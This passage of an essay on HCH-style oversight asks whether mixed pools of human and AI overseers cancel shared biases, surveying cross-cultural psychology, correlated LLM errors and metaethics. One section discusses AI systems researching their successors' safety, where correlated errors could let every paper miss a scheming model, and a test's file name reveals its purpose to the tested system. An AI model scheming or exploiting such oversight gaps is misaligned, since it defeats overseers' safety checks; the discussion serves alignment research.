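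Other studies suggest that models don't share every human leaning. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* gave two OpenAI models the trolley problem 1,000 times each, asking whether to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley from a group of people towards one person. o1-mini said yes 99.2% of the time and GPT-4o 41.5%. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* reports that models' average scores on a questionnaire about prejudice against animals ranged from 1.8 to 3.3 out of 7, compared with about 3.6 for Americans. Disregard for animals is a plausible species-wide fault, so AI members might move a pool's answers in a useful direction here. But agreeing with kind statements on a questionnaire is easy, and the models may have learned which answers people approve of.

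### Errors that AI models share with each other

Mixing different AI models is also less useful than it sounds. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight (2025)* found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that mistakes are more similar among more accurate models and among models that share a developer or basic design.

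Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether pairing models from different families solves the problem. They gave 15 models true and false claims and measured how often two models both accepted the same false one. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens with probability

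p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one test, they read the models' judgments from their internal activity and found that using models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version of the test it rose slightly. The formula helps explain this. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers their joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that each accept 8% of false claims has the same effect, so accuracy can matter as much as variety. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

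One proposed test can detect some shared errors without an answer key. It presents each model with a claim and its opposite separately, such as "seven is less than nine" and "seven is more than nine". If two models accept both statements, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. It would miss Hugh's discount for the same reason.

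In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute worry about shared errors in a setting with much higher stakes, where AI systems research whether the next AI system is safe. Suppose ten research papers all conclude that the next system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If each paper had a 30% chance of missing a schemer and their errors were independent, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong in a way that would hide scheming, they will all miss it at least 10% of the time.

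Bowkis and colleagues expect more of these hidden connections among AI systems doing research than among human researchers, because copies of a model share their training and internal settings. Training on human approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some errors may be "alien mistakes", unlike any that a human would make. In their example, an AI system writes a test for scheming and saves it under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested.

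Human reviewers won't think to look for alien mistakes, but a pool needs them to cancel human errors. AI members might therefore be more useful for raising objections than for casting votes. If a human panel gives the illness near the waste store a fifth of the weight because it is 300 years off, and several AI systems give it full weight, Hugh can learn from the disagreement where to look, though not who is right.

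## Which biases are shared by nearly all humans

The more people share Hugh's discount on distant suffering, the less likely a mixed pool is to correct it. Psychologists have compared biases across dozens of countries and learned a fair amount about choices involving money, less about moral judgment, and very little about the faults that most worry critics of HCH, such as disregard for animals and for people in the far future.

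### What would show a bias to be species-wide

A similar average in every country isn't enough. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100 and the average answer worldwide is 90. At least three patterns would produce that average:

| How people answer | Average of a large mixed pool | Who has the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone says about 90 | 90 | Almost nobody |
| In every society, half say 80 and half say 100 | 90 | Half of Hugh's neighbours |
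| In half of all societies everyone says 80, and in the rest everyone says 100 | 90 | Everyone in half of all societies |

The patterns differ once members of the pool can object or explain themselves. If nearly everyone says 90, hardly anyone will object. If half of every society says 100, Hugh can find someone in his own society to correct him. Every country averages 90 in both cases, so researchers have to look at individuals as well as country averages to distinguish them.

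A species-wide bias must skew judgment in the same direction in most individuals and most societies, including small-scale ones such as those of hunter-gatherers, herders or subsistence farmers. People in Helsinki and Seoul live far apart, but they have all spent years in classrooms and use money, clocks and screens every day. A bias that comes from schooling would therefore look universal in a survey of cities. It would also remain in any pool of overseers recruited from cities, though a designer who knew its source could look for members without it.

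Many studies report how much of the variation in answers lies between countries rather than between people in the same country. In the earlier model of error, this share is C² / (C² + P² + O²). It limits how much a pool from many countries can improve on an equally large pool of Hugh's compatriots. If the share is 10%, the improvement is at most a tenth of one person's variance. But the share, like a correlation, gives no information about the shared bias, s.

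### Narrow samples and effects that disappear

In 2010 the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that their field had drawn conclusions about humanity from a small and unusual group, people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, dispute the argument's best-known example, a visual illusion, but find the general criticism convincing.

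Some famous biases may not exist anywhere. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018) repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 held up by the usual statistical standard. A more recent replication, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, had similarly mixed results. In one well-known problem, people were supposedly much more willing to spend 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 item than on a $125 one. In the replication, 11% would do it for the cheaper item and 7% for the more expensive one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

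Klein and colleagues report that the project found little difference between WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures, and that the size of an effect depended more on which effect was tested than on who took part. If this is true of biases in general, overseers from other countries will mostly make the same mistakes as Hugh's compatriots, and including them will help little. But a student in Delhi may have more in common with a student in Chicago than with a farmer in a remote village, and the project missed most of the people who live least like Westerners because participants did the tasks in a laboratory or online.

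### Choices between risks

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes some of the best-tested biases in how people choose between risky options. They compared people's choices with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability.

One departure from that standard is the certainty effect. Suppose one way of repairing the waste store will certainly save 300 people, and another has an 80% chance of saving 400. Many people prefer the certain repair. If both chances are divided by four, the choice is between a 25% chance of saving 300 and a 20% chance of saving 400. Many people then prefer the second repair, although dividing both chances by the same number shouldn't change which is better.

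In their 1979 study, Kahneman and Tversky tested students and academics in Israel, Sweden and the United States on choices about money. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri et al. (2020) put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Five of the six effects appeared in every country, though most were weaker than in 1979. The sixth, the tendency to play safe with gains and gamble with losses, replicated in only 73% of the tests. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, 84% of people played safe with gains, but 56% also played safe with losses.

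Finding five effects in 19 countries is impressive, but 14 of those countries are in Europe, and two thirds of the participants had been to university. The effects were also far from universal among individuals. Averaged over 13 pairs of questions, 47% of paired answers fitted prospect theory but not expected utility theory, 44% fitted both, and 9% fitted neither. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that research on risk has largely ignored the minority whose choices differ from the majority's.

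A large panel's vote could still show the bias almost every time, even if fewer than half of its members have it. Suppose 47% of the panel choose the certain repair in the first question and switch to the repair that might save 400 in the second, while 9% switch the other way. The remaining 44% are consistent and divide evenly between the two repairs. Then 69% vote for the certain repair in the first question, and 69% vote for the other one in the second. One person picked at random would avoid this inconsistency 53% of the time.

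Voting in a mixed pool can fail to remove a bias that most people don't have, as long as those who have it lean the same way and the others don't lean either way. The strict test for a species-wide bias therefore excludes some biases that voting won't remove.

Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, in *Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries*, found that culture influenced people's choices between risky options more when they read about the options than when they learned about them by trying them. Overseers in HCH work almost entirely from written descriptions, so their errors might differ between countries more than everyday errors do. This offers some encouragement for using a mixed pool.

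### Impatience about money

The well-studied bias closest to Hugh's discount is temporal discounting, the preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin et al., 2022) reports a survey of 13,629 people in 61 countries. In one question, Americans chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, with the amounts adjusted to local incomes elsewhere. The paper combines the answers into a score from 0 to 19, with higher scores for greater impatience.

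People in every country discounted to some extent. The average impatience score was 10.3, and national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries explained no more than 20% of the variation in scores. Still, if scores follow bell curves with the published averages and spreads, a randomly chosen Argentine would be more impatient than a randomly chosen Japanese person about 92% of the time. A mixed pool would therefore give less extreme answers than either country alone, but it would still discount.

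It's unclear how much of this discounting is a mistake. If prices rise by more than 10% a year, $500 now buys more than $550 will in a year, and people discounted gains most heavily where inflation was extreme. Inconsistent choices are better evidence of bias. For example, many people would rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, but would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year. About 40% of participants showed this pattern, and 54% showed at least one of the inconsistencies that the researchers tested. All the inconsistencies occurred in every country, and differences between countries explained only 2% to 8% of the variation in four of them. Ruggeri and colleagues call discounting "globalizable (though not universal)" because it occurs in every country but not in every person.

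Other research gives culture a larger role. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* describes a survey by Wang and colleagues of students in 45 countries, in which discount rates varied widely from place to place. The rates were strongly related to people's attitudes to time, but had little or no relation to income, inflation or interest rates. However, all the non-Western participants were students of economics or business. *Universal time preference* combines estimates from many studies and also shows a regional pattern, with the greatest patience in Anglo-American countries and in central and northern Europe.

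The participants in these studies were deciding when to receive or pay their own money, over a year or two, whereas Hugh is deciding how much a stranger's pain in 300 years should count. Someone might be unable to wait for a pay cheque and still believe that a future child's illness matters as much as a present child's. The studies make it plausible that people everywhere give extra weight to the present, but they don't show that they all share Hugh's moral discount.

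### An illusion under dispute

Errors of perception are easier to identify because anyone can check them with a ruler. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line ending in fins that splay outwards looks longer than an equally long line ending in arrowheads. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and co-workers showed versions of the illusion to nearly 2,000 people from 16 groups around the world. Americans in Evanston, Illinois, saw it strongly, while the San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, hardly seemed to see it.

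Segall's team suggested that carpentry was responsible, because people who grow up among walls and boxes may learn to read the fins as corners and so misjudge the lines. According to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, psychologists then found similar cultural differences with other illusions. Henrich and his co-authors made the San result their leading example, arguing that if people don't even see lines in the same way, it is hard to be sure that any psychological process is the same everywhere.

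Amir and Firestone think the theory is almost certainly false. They describe an experiment in which guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When shown the illusion, the fish swam to the line that looks longer to people. Horses, pigeons and lizards have behaved similarly in other experiments. Surgeons in India removed cataracts from nine children who had been nearly or completely blind since birth, and all nine saw the illusion within hours of the bandages coming off. People who have always been blind also experience it when they feel the lines as raised ridges. Neither group can have learned to see corners in a drawing by looking at walls and boxes.

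The original data have problems too. Segall's team left out many participants who gave odd answers, including more than half of some groups. With everyone included, the Zulu sample came closer to the Western ones, although most Zulus in the study lived in round houses. South African miners, who worked around rails and tunnels, were one of the groups least affected by the illusion. One experimenter admitted to an impulse to correct people who gave unexpected answers. An earlier study by the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found that two forest peoples in southern India saw a stronger illusion than the English did.

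These are good reasons to doubt that some peoples are immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, but other illusions do seem to vary between peoples. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider set of figures on people in British and American cities, a growing town in Namibia and rural Namibian villages. It reports profound differences and rejects Amir and Firestone's view that culture has little influence. The clearest case is the Coffer illusion, a picture in which people can see either rectangles or circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* found that 97% of British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw them first. Among the Himba, a herding people of Namibia, 96% of participants from traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first.

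In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones. The evidence on who sees it is harder to reconcile. Guppies seem to see it, but Bremner and colleagues found that traditional Himba children showed no sign of it until the age of nine or ten, and that it was weaker in Himba adults than in British ones. Perhaps many animals have the underlying tendency, and upbringing strengthens or weakens it in people. If so, a mixed pool of overseers would reduce this kind of error but not remove it.

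Differences in what people notice are more useful to HCH than differences in how strongly they see an illusion. If the waste store's plans contained something like the Coffer picture, almost everyone on a panel of Londoners would report rectangles, and adding more Londoners wouldn't help. One Himba villager could tell them to look for circles, and they could then check for themselves. As with the clay linings, the villager's advice helps only if the others hear it before they vote.

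### Sacrifice and intention

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 visitors to Moral Machine, a website designed mainly to explore the ethics of self-driving cars. The visitors judged three versions of the trolley problem, each with five workers in danger:

| Version | How the five survive | Average share in favour |
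|---|---|---|
| Switch | Someone diverts the trolley to a side track, where it kills one worker | 81% |
| Loop | Someone diverts it to a track where one worker's body stops it | 72% |
| Footbridge | Someone pushes a large man into its path | 51% |

People in all 42 countries ranked the trolley dilemmas in the same order. Few findings about morality are as consistent, though participants chose to take part and about a third were young, college-educated men. In a smaller comparison in Many Labs 2, people favoured Switch over Loop in 17 of 19 countries. The two exceptions had small samples, and their differences could easily be due to chance.

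The levels of support varied much more than the order. Part of the variation followed relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Fewer people accepted the sacrifice where relational mobility was low (correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 across the countries with data). Awad and colleagues suggest that this is because people tend to distrust anyone who would sacrifice one person for five, and losing a friend is worse where friends are hard to replace. If that is right, some disagreement between countries reflects how socially risky it is to think or say certain things, and making nodes anonymous might change the answers as effectively as adding foreign members.

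These differences matter most for the footbridge case, where opinion is almost evenly split. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another would push the man, large panels from the two countries would almost certainly reach opposite verdicts. A mixed panel's verdict would depend on how many people came from each country. The trolley studies also offer little information about small-scale societies, although *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among a farming people in Nicaragua.

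Judgments about intention better show how much small-scale societies can differ. Most Westerners think it obvious that deliberate harm is worse than accidental harm. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Clark Barrett and colleagues tested this view in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones, Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa. Across the whole sample, people judged intentional acts about five times as severely as accidents, according to Live Science's *Right or Wrong?*. The difference was greatest in the two Western societies, and much smaller on the Fijian island of Yasawa and among the Himba and the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Africa.

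The study's abstract says that intentions sometimes played no role, while Medical Xpress (2016) reports that every society took them into account to some degree. Both could be right if people in some places ignored intention for certain wrongs but not for others. A blog post, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, criticizes the study for serious weaknesses in its theory and methods.

People may also be answering a different question from the one the researcher has in mind. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) studied how people in Madagascar respond to incest. People there expect disaster to follow even if the couple didn't know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. The same people understand intention well when they discuss other wrongs, and even in cases of incest, so their response probably doesn't come from indifference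 to intention. They seem to be thinking about blame and about a threat to society at once. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* adds that people everywhere judge some acts only by what happened.

Unlike a pool of Western students, a mixed pool would notice this kind of difference. Suppose an engineer accidentally damages the waste store's lining, and HCH has to decide on a penalty. A tree of Hughs from Los Angeles would probably recommend a mild one. Overseers from Yasawa might give more weight to the damage, and the disagreement would at least prompt someone to ask what the penalty is for.

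### Favouring one's own people and one's own time

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, tested whether people favour their compatriots. Their 18,411 participants received ten units of money, mostly hypothetical, and decided how many to give to a partner. Each unit they gave away doubled, and the partner had the same choice. The partner came from their own nation, another nation, or an unnamed one.

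People gave more to compatriots in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The difference was about as large when choices were private as when participants expected them to be published, so concern for reputation doesn't seem to explain it. Culturally distant nations didn't differ more in this bias than similar ones did. The average effect was fairly small, at 0.22 on a standard scale of effect size. Nations ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, though some of that range is probably due to chance.

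The published figures also show that a bias can be nearly universal among nations but not among people. The average favouritism was 0.29 on the study's own scale, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between nations and 1.25 between people in the same nation. If these figures share a scale and follow bell curves, about 99% of nations favour their own people on average, but only about 59% of individuals do. This estimate is rough because each person made only 12 decisions. Even so, a 59% lean is enough to make a majority vote fail, since most members of a panel of 101 drawn from such a population would lean that way about 97% of the time.

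Romano and colleagues note that earlier studies of less industrialised societies found larger differences in how much people favour their own group. Those studies used different games, so it's unclear whether the societies or the methods caused the differences. Some of the favouritism may be reasonable, since people expected more generosity from compatriots, and those expectations correlated with giving them more.

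A mixed pool would handle favouritism towards one's own nation better than its prevalence suggests, because people favour different nations. If HCH has to divide money between Kenya and Finland, Kenyan overseers will lean towards Kenya and Finnish ones towards Finland. With equal numbers and equally strong leanings, the errors cancel. The bias does harm mainly when some of the affected nations have no members in the pool, or when the question is whether it is acceptable to put one's own nation first, since Kenyans and Finns may agree on that general principle.

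A mixed pool can't correct for bias about time in this way. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. An act that is far away for a Finn may be close to home for a Kenyan, so a pool with both can correct for distance, but all its members live in the same century. If people discount the future as they discount the past, every member will lean towards the present, including members from the town beside the waste store.

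That is the best cross-cultural evidence that Hugh's discount may be species-wide. It is indirect, because the study was about condemning past wrongs rather than preventing future harm, but it covered small-scale societies, which most of the larger studies left out. People also seem to care less about socially distant people. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* found that social distance affected discounting in Hunan in China, in St. Louis, and among the Turkana of Kenya.

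### Large numbers and animals

The large studies of choice and morality described above did not test scope neglect. The trolley results show that people in many countries care whether one person dies or five, but five is a number anyone can picture. A person could save the five and still value 200,000 lives hardly more than 2,000. The fundraising experiments on unit asking weren't designed to compare cultures, so they don't show how widespread the fault is either. If scope neglect comes from reacting to any large number with the same feeling, it is unlikely to be confined to a few societies. Researchers could check this fairly easily by asking people in many societies how much they value saving 2,000 lives and saving 200,000.

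Evidence about how humans regard animals is also thin. The human scores on the questionnaire mentioned earlier came from Americans, so they can't establish what humans in general think. Complete disregard for animals is certainly not universal, since Jains, for instance, regard harming them as a serious wrong. A mixed pool would contain some dissenters like these, though they would probably lose a vote. The pool also can't include animals, whereas it could include people from both sides of a dispute between Kenya and Finland.

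### Which biases a mixed pool would cancel

The table sorts these findings by how much people and cultures differ. Its last column is a judgment about what averaging or voting would do, leaving aside whether discussion would help.

| Bias or tendency | Differences between people | Differences between cultures | Would a mixed pool cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer illusion | Mostly in strength | Disputed | Probably not, but a ruler would |
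| Seeing rectangles before circles in the Coffer picture | Small within each group | Very large | Yes, if both groups have enough members |
| Certainty effect | Large, with many people unaffected | Small among 19 mostly European countries | No |
| Impatience about money | Large | Up to 20% of the variation | It would moderate the extremes only |
| Favouring compatriots | Large | Small among 42 nations, perhaps larger among small-scale societies | Yes between nations in the pool, but not for outsiders |
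| Accepting Switch more than Loop, and Loop more than Footbridge | Large, especially on Footbridge | Same order in 42 countries, different levels | Not the order, but it would average the levels |
| Judging intentional harm more harshly than accidents | Unclear | Large | Partly |
| Judging wrongs less harshly if they are far away | Unclear | Similar pattern in seven societies | Probably, if people from each place take part |
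| Judging wrongs less harshly if they are long past | Unclear | Similar pattern in seven societies | No |
| Scope neglect | Unclear | Little evidence | Probably not |
| Giving animals little weight | Considerable | Little evidence | Probably not |

### What surveys of living people cannot show

Researchers usually find a bias by varying something and seeing whether people's answers change. Romano's team varied the partner's nationality because they suspected it would matter. Nobody designs an experiment to test for a fault they don't suspect, so the table, like the historical record, includes only faults that somebody has noticed.

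Adding countries wouldn't reveal a blind spot shared by everyone now alive, but comparing generations might. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that acceptance of sacrifices like the one in the footbridge dilemma has risen steadily over recent decades, reaching about 45% to 60% among people born after 1990. Moral opinions that look consistent across countries today may therefore vary over a century. Overseers can compare their opinions only with those recorded by earlier generations, since they can't consult later ones.

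Most moral studies also measure agreement rather than error. Researchers can measure the error in the Müller-Lyer illusion because they know the length of the lines, but for distant suffering they know only what people answer. In the earlier model, a perfect survey of everyone on Earth would leave t + s, the truth plus the shared bias. Suppose the result were that harm in 300 years should count for a fifth as much as harm today. The truth could be that it should count in full, which would make the shared bias minus four fifths, or that a fifth is right and there is no bias. Both explanations fit the survey, and asking more people wouldn't help to choose between them.

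## Whether a fault shared by everyone is an error

If everyone on Earth thinks that harm in 300 years should count for a fifth as much as harm today, they are mistaken only if something makes another figure correct. The model of error assumes a right answer, t. Jury theorems make the same assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reliance on facts about correctness their central philosophical commitment. A guilty verdict, for example, is correct if the defendant committed the crime. Jury theorems could also apply to a group's values or preferences, but only if these can be correct or incorrect, which is more controversial. If nothing makes a moral answer correct, no formula can show that a larger or more varied panel is more likely to get it right.

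In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell distinguish training AI to identify actions that people consider good from training it to identify actions that are objectively good, even if most people now alive would disagree. They take no side on whether objective goodness exists, and set it aside because it "is not yet available as a target for AI training". That is reasonable for people who have to train something, but it leaves open whether the people supplying the data could all be wrong.

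There are at least three candidates for the standard:

| Standard | What makes a moral answer correct | When a bias that everyone shares is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Moral facts | Facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes | Whenever it leads people away from the facts, even if nobody ever notices |
| Ideal reflection | What people would endorse after reflecting under ideal conditions | Only if such reflection would remove it |
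| HCH | Whatever HCH answers | Only if HCH's answer is free of it |

The three standards can disagree about the low weight that nearly everyone gives to distant strangers. Hugh would do far more for a sick child in his own street than for one on another continent or one who will live beside the waste store in 300 years.

### Moral facts that don't depend on us

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) describes realism as the view that some truths about what is good, or what people have reason to do, hold independently of all our attitudes. On this view, Hitler would still be morally depraved if everyone came to approve of him after long reflection.

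On this view, the whole species can be wrong about distant strangers. Perhaps a child's pain counts equally wherever and whenever it occurs, and hardly any human has ever given it full weight. But realism alone doesn't imply that people care too little. A fifth could be exactly the right weight, or people could already care too much about strangers.

Agreement is the obvious evidence about moral facts, but it is weak evidence if people would have agreed whatever the truth was, as with the economists who had all read the same figures.

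### What evolution does to the evidence

Street lists six judgments that people tend to make across cultures and periods. Two of them are that we have greater obligations to our own children than to complete strangers, and that we have a reason to treat people well if they have treated us well. She then reverses each judgment. A creature that put strangers before its own offspring, or harmed whoever had helped it, would leave few descendants. Natural selection can therefore explain why the original judgments are common and the reversed ones are not, without assuming that any of them are true.

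The same theory predicts little concern for distant strangers. Helping one's children spreads one's genes because children carry copies of them, and helping a neighbour can benefit the helper if the neighbour returns the favour. People on another continent would not have returned our ancestors' favours. Even a direct descendant ten generations (about 300 years) later inherits on average only about a thousandth (1/2¹⁰) of an ancestor's DNA.

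Street thinks selection acted on inclinations simpler than moral opinions, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its young, and that these influenced the judgments people made once they could speak and reflect. If humans had evolved more like social insects, they might value their own survival only as far as it helped the community. She calls her evolutionary account speculative, and her conclusions depend on its being roughly right.

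An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the value of agreement as evidence. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that distant pain matters less than nearby pain and 50% confident that it matters just as much, then learns that nearly everyone treats it as mattering less.

| How people came to agree | Chance of this agreement if distant pain matters less | Chance if it matters equally | Resulting belief that it matters less |
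|---|---|---|---|
| Their judgments mostly follow the moral facts | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Their judgments partly follow the facts | 90% | 45% | 67% |
| Selection would have made them agree either way | 90% | 90% | 50% |

In the last row, the agreement is no evidence, however many countries it covers. The belief that distant strangers matter less still ends at 50% rather than zero, because the evolutionary explanation removes one reason for holding it without showing that distant strangers matter equally. Anyone who believes they matter equally needs some other support for that view, and can expect similar questions about where it came from.

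Selection also needn't give everyone the same leanings. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) models people who repeatedly play simple two-person games with randomly chosen partners. Each game gives the players some amount of reproductive success, or fitness, but they act on that amount plus a moral bonus. For example, a player who values fairness gets a bonus when both players receive similar amounts of fitness. A moral principle is stable if people who hold it have at least as many offspring on average as anyone else, even after a few people adopt another principle.

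Every game in the model has at least two stable principles, so people with different moral leanings can coexist. Fairness is stable in every type of game, but care for others is not. Fitness alone decides which principles last, and moral truth plays no part. The model therefore fits Street's suspicion about where morality comes from, but it also gives some hope that a mixed pool would contain people who care about different things.

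### Can realists answer the argument?

Street argues against realism as a whole. Realists must either deny that natural selection had any connection with the moral truth or explain what the connection was. If they deny it, relying on our moral judgments is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, since we would arrive only by luck.

One reply is that people can correct their inclinations through reflection, since humans have spent thousands of years examining them and rejecting some. Street accepts that reflection has changed morality a great deal, but she argues that it can only test some moral judgments against others. If selection distorted all of them, the judgments people use as tests are distorted too. When Hugh checks his discount against his belief that a person's date of birth doesn't matter, for instance, he is relying on a second judgment that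 could be just as wrong. A tree of Hughs or of different people has the same problem.

Realists can instead say that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that humans might have evolved to respond to reasons as cheetahs evolved to run fast. Street calls this the tracking account, and thinks a simpler explanation, which requires no moral truths, is better. People who felt they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more descendants. Also, an animal that fails to notice a predator is likely to die young, but it is much less clear how failing to notice a moral truth would affect its survival.

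Her last objection to tracking applies directly to distant strangers. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and many now think this is wrong. If it is wrong, moral truth can't explain why the tendency is so common. So a realist who believes that distant strangers count in full must admit that selection led people away from the truth in at least this case.

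Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to tracking all fail, and that the account is less implausible than most people assume. His argument would support moral realism, but it might not help those who want to correct Hugh. If selection generally led people towards moral truths, then the fact that nearly everyone shares a leaning, such as the discount, is some evidence that the leaning is right.

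Some realists identify moral facts with natural facts, much as chemists identify water with H₂O. Natural facts have effects, so animals could have evolved to notice them. Street replies that this only postpones the problem, because these realists still have to know which natural facts are the moral ones, and natural selection may have influenced their opinions about that too.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues instead that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a certain moral claim is true and the other if it is false. Either way, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts they already had about moral knowledge. One such claim could be that pain is usually bad. If it is true, selection gave people a correct belief, though it favored that belief only because it aided reproduction. If it is false, realists who believed it were wrong anyway. This may be enough to defend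 realism, but it doesn't restore agreement as evidence, because people would have agreed that pain is usually bad whether or not it is.

Another common reply is that the argument proves too much. As *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) presents it, if evolution undermines objective reasons for action, it also undermines objective reasons for belief, and it would be absurd to think that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. For HCH, this would mean that evolution undermines Hugh's reasoning about the clay lining as much as his ethics. The two cases do seem different in practice, since a bad theory about linings will eventually produce a leak, but deciding what the leak shows also takes judgment about what counts as a good reason.

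One critic says that Street's argument about pain is aimed at a straw man, because realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel claimed only that the badness of pain is independent of what anyone believes or judges, not that it is independent of how the pain feels to the sufferer. On this version of realism, the illness near the waste store is bad because of what it will be like for the people who have it, and their distance from Hugh doesn't make it less bad. He could still owe more to his own children.

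### What people would endorse on reflection

The second standard allows for error without needing facts independent of human attitudes. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* quotes a well-known version from the philosopher Roderick Firth, published in 1952. Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer's reaction makes the act right. As Kawall explains, ideal observers in such theories don't detect a rightness that was already there.

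A summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, describes Firth's ideal observer as someone who knows every non-moral fact, can perceive or imagine everything fully, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left out moral knowledge because including it would make the definition circular.

Such an observer would lack several of Hugh's reasons for discounting distant strangers, because nobody is near or far to the observer, and an illness 300 years away is as vivid as one next door. But a normal person with no stake in the matter might still approve of parents who put their own children first. The observer could therefore reject Hugh's claim that a distant child's pain is less bad, while accepting that Hugh may do more for his own child.

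Ben-Moshe thinks Firth's observer is too godlike for people to know how it would react or why they should care. He prefers the "impartial spectator" of the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith, which people construct from ordinary experience. They learn to see themselves as others see them, notice that real onlookers are often ignorant or biased, and start to imagine one who isn't. In Ben-Moshe's reading, they construct this spectator in two stages. At the first stage, it applies their society's own standards fairly, and might consider only other slaveholders when judging a slaveholder. At the second, it considers everyone an act affects, and so can condemn slavery itself.

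Different people could help Hugh reach the second stage by showing him how he looks to foreigners. People who haven't been born can't do this, so he would have to imagine their view.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a more personal version of this standard, in which something is valuable for a particular person if, and because, an idealised version of that person would value it. In one of his examples, Denny knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. If he imagined those lives vividly, he would rather donate. By this standard, Denny is mistaken to give distant strangers so little weight.

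Giovanni has three beliefs that don't fit together:

- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is fine to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would give up the third belief. Giovanni would then go on buying suits, which would not be an error by his own standard. Someone else might give up the second belief and start donating. Either change would remove the contradiction, so consistency alone doesn't determine how much distant strangers count.

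### Which idealised self?

Carlsmith's main worry is that there are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different values. Someone who knew everything might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines such a version of himself asking for a universe full of strange patterns of light, which aren't conscious and which it can't explain to him, when he could make a world of happy puppies instead. It's unclear whether the giant mind has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

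Even ordinary experiences raise the problem. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but turns most of its altruistic readers into egoists. If ideal reflection includes reading it, Hugh's idealised self may care nothing for distant strangers. If it doesn't, somebody has to justify leaving the novel out without appealing to an independent moral truth, which this standard was meant not to need.

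Hugh could choose the procedure himself. But his present preferences about how to reflect may be confused or mistaken, and it isn't obvious why they should overrule his other wishes. If he wants to favour his family but also wishes he didn't, the second wish doesn't automatically override the first. Letting his idealised self choose the procedure is circular. Someone who had been brainwashed might also describe the brainwashing as enlightenment.

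Idealized reflection also has no natural stopping point. If the standard is what ten copies of Hugh would conclude after a thousand years, one can ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years, and the same goes for the number of levels in an HCH tree. Irving and Askell raise a similar doubt in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They define alignment through reflective equilibrium, but think it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for real humans, whose moral judgments come from a messy combination of many parts of the brain.

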